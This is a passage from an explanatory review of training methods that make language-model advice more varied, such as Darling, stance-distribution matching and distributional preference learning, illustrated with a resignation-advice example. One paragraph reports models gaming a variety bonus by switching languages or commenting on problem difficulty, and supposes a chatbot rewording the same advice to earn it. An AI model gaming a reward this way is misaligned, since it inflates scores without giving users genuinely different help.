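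Preference-matching training brought the tuned models closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did, but the match was still far from exact. The KL divergence from those preferences was 2.23 with standard training and 1.57 with preference matching for Llama-2-7B, and 1.16 and 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Even an exact match would reproduce the raters' votes, which may differ from what the users need.

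### Rewarding variety directly

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs, a method they call inverse probability scaling. Suppose ten sampled replies contain six As, three Bs and one C, all with a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are 1.7 for each A, 3.3 for each B and 10 for C, so training moves the model toward C. Training settles when each option's probability is proportional to its reward, so these three equally good options would each have a probability of one third.

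In a test on a small grid with four equally good regions, standard training ended up in one region, while the new method reached all four. Its distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for standard training.

Applying this to advice would require choosing the scale of the rewards carefully. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would give A, B and C shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. Adding 10 to every score would change the shares to 36%, 33% and 31%, even though raters' preferences depend only on the differences between scores, which stay the same. Many poor options could also take up a large combined share. A hundred reckless suggestions with a reward of 0.05 each would make up 62.5% of the model's answers if the only other options were three good ones with a reward of 1 each.

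*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that multiplies an answer's quality score by a variety score. A classifier groups the sampled answers by meaning, and an answer's variety score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In the sample of ten replies, that is 4/9 for an A, 7/9 for a B and 1 for the only C. An A with a quality of 0.9 therefore gets a combined score of 0.4, while a mediocre C with a quality of 0.5 gets 0.5.

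As C becomes more common, its variety score falls. Without a KL penalty, three options of equal quality would again settle at a third each. If C had 80% of the quality of the other two, it would settle at about 23%, and at half their quality or less, it would disappear. The product therefore works like a quality threshold that depends on the number of other options.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from real chatbot conversations and counted the distinct answers among ten samples. The original model gave 5.28 on average. Training for quality alone reduced this to 2.08, while DivPO gave 4.34 and Darling gave 5.49. Darling also improved quality, winning 55.2% of comparisons on a standard test, while quality-only training won 48.7%.

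In one published example resembling a request for advice, a user asked which website to check first for a leather wallet and wanted a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, its answers were more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but they suited the user less because each included the reasons the user had said they didn't need.

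A variety score also has to measure differences in meaning. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, models solving math problems sometimes earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. A chatbot could similarly earn it by repeating the same advice, such as talking to the manager, in increasingly unusual words.

### Keeping disagreement visible

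The methods above still give each answer a single quality score, which hides the difference between advice that everyone finds acceptable and advice that helps a few people a lot. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of possible scores instead. A wide range may mean that raters have needs or standards the prompt doesn't mention.

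A developer can then train the model to avoid answers that serve some people very badly. The table includes the short and long replies that the hundred employees compared, along with a reply that simply advises resigning.

| Reply | Value to the 90 who shouldn't resign | Value to the 10 who should | Value to the worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to your manager | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Talk to your manager, with an explanation of when resigning makes sense | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
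| Resign | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first reply wins a majority vote, but a cautious rule that maximizes the value to the worst-served tenth picks the second. That reply gives the ten people their option without recommending it to the other 90. This is the most promising result in the group for personal advice, because the model doesn't have to give anyone a random recommendation.

The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues depends on estimating the range correctly, but they leave open when it can do so. Because comparisons record need poorly, the reward model's estimates might not reflect how badly the first reply serves the ten.

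### Setting a target for each perspective

Stance-distribution matching, a training method from Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer decide how often each perspective should appear. The model is then trained to maximize reward while staying close to that target. The method is based on two theorems.

The first theorem states that the target changes the total share of each perspective but preserves the ratios between replies within it. If two replies both recommend resigning, and ordinary preference tuning makes one three times as likely as the other, the target may make both more likely, but the ratio stays 3 to 1. The model therefore keeps what it has learned about which version of the advice is better.

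The second theorem gives those shares. If ordinary tuning would give perspective i a share of pᵢ and the target is qᵢ, the new share is proportional to

pᵢ^(1−α) × qᵢ^α.

Here α = λ/(λ + β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty and λ is the weight of the penalty for missing the target. The paper uses the inverses of both weights. The table shows how a 60/30/10 target affects a model that would otherwise almost always recommend A.

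| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The target has to be strong to help C much. Halfway between the two distributions, C still gets only about 1%, because the formula averages logarithms and C starts with a probability near zero. But while λ is fixed, weakening the KL penalty alone can't make a perspective vanish.

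During training, one judge model identifies which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates each reply's position on that value. The method pools the ratings from all those prompts and compares them with the target. In a preliminary evaluation with two settings, a Llama model moved closer to its target on one cultural value while learning to favor one side of a second value.

Pooling the prompts lets the model suit its advice to the person much better. With a separate target for each prompt, the model would be trained to recommend resigning in 10% of its replies to the woman with savings and a doctor's warning. With a pooled target, it can give her that advice every time and never give it to an indebted parent, as long as 10% of all its replies recommend resigning. But the model could also meet this target by giving the advice to the wrong people, so training must also reward advice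 that suits the person.

### Who chooses the shares

Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of target to the developer and say that how to choose it needs more research. The other methods also favor certain shares for the options, even if nobody chose them explicitly. Annotation-based training preserves the shares in pretraining text, preference matching preserves the shares in raters' preferences, and inverse probability scaling gives equal shares to equally rewarded options.

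Surveys offer a more open basis for a target, and models can learn from them. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the shares of people who gave each answer to political questions. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17. But Jo found that a model trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so matching shares in one area can harm performance in another.

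A survey can measure how often people resign or approve of resigning, but the target for how often a chatbot recommends it should depend on how many of the people who ask would be better off resigning. These numbers may differ, and they change. If people wrote to the chatbot mainly when they were desperate, talking to the manager might suit 50 of every 100, a job search 30 and resigning 20. A strict 60/30/10 target would then let the chatbot give suitable advice to at most 90 of them, even if it knew what each one needed.

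Population shares are therefore useful for checking a large collection of advice, but they are a poor rule for answering one person. If a panel of advisers thinks that about 10% of the people in a test set should resign and the chatbot tells only 0.1% of them to, something is probably wrong. For lists, the target could instead be that the chatbot includes the main options in every reply and explains whom each would suit. None of these studies tested that target.

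### What the methods do for a single answer

Each method has a different ideal result when the hundred employees send the same sentence and each receives one recommendation. The table assumes that examples and raters favor A, B and C in proportions of 60/30/10.

| Method | A | B | C | People served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommending A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Spectrum Tuning, preference matching or a fully enforced 60/30/10 target | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46 |
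| TOFU with the settings above | 46% | 35% | 19% | 40 |
| Inverse probability scaling or Darling, if all three options have equal rewards | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

When C is chosen at random, the more often it comes up, the fewer people get suitable advice. The extra variety can help if people's messages show who needs C and training also rewards using that information. Kumar and colleagues' two-step method for advice did this by using the human reply to each post as a guide to the approach the post called for.

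Most of the evidence for these methods comes from stories, invented people, surveys and mathematics problems, not from advice. The survey predictions in the Spectrum Tuning study come closest to measuring fit, and they improved on an ordinary assistant's predictions by about two percentage points.

### Where a quality threshold helps and where it does harm

A quality threshold can stop a method from promoting options merely because they are rare. In the DivPO example, the cutoff of 7 kept the advice to resign with savings and excluded "quit tomorrow". But the result depends on what the score measures.

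Suppose raters see only the sentence about the tiring job and score each recommendation by whether it would suit them. Talking to the manager averages 0.6, a job search 0.3 and resigning 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would remove resigning, although it is right for ten people, and a threshold of 0.05 could let in harmful suggestions that a few raters liked. No threshold can reliably separate valid minority advice from bad advice, because the score measures popularity.

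The threshold works better if raters know the person's circumstances. Informed raters would score resigning high for the woman with savings and low for the indebted parent. If the prompt lacks those facts, raters can judge a conditional reply instead, such as "consider resigning if your health is suffering and you could live on savings for six months". That reply can pass a strict threshold because it doesn't tell the parent to resign.

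Another weakness of DivPO's cutoff is that it depends on the worst reply in the pool. Adding an eighth reply with a score of −10 to the seven above would double the range and lower the cutoff at ρ = 30% from 7 to 4, without any of the other replies improving. If every reply in the pool were poor, the best would still pass. For advice that could damage someone's income or health, a fixed minimum standard would be safer, with variety rewarded only among the replies that meet it.
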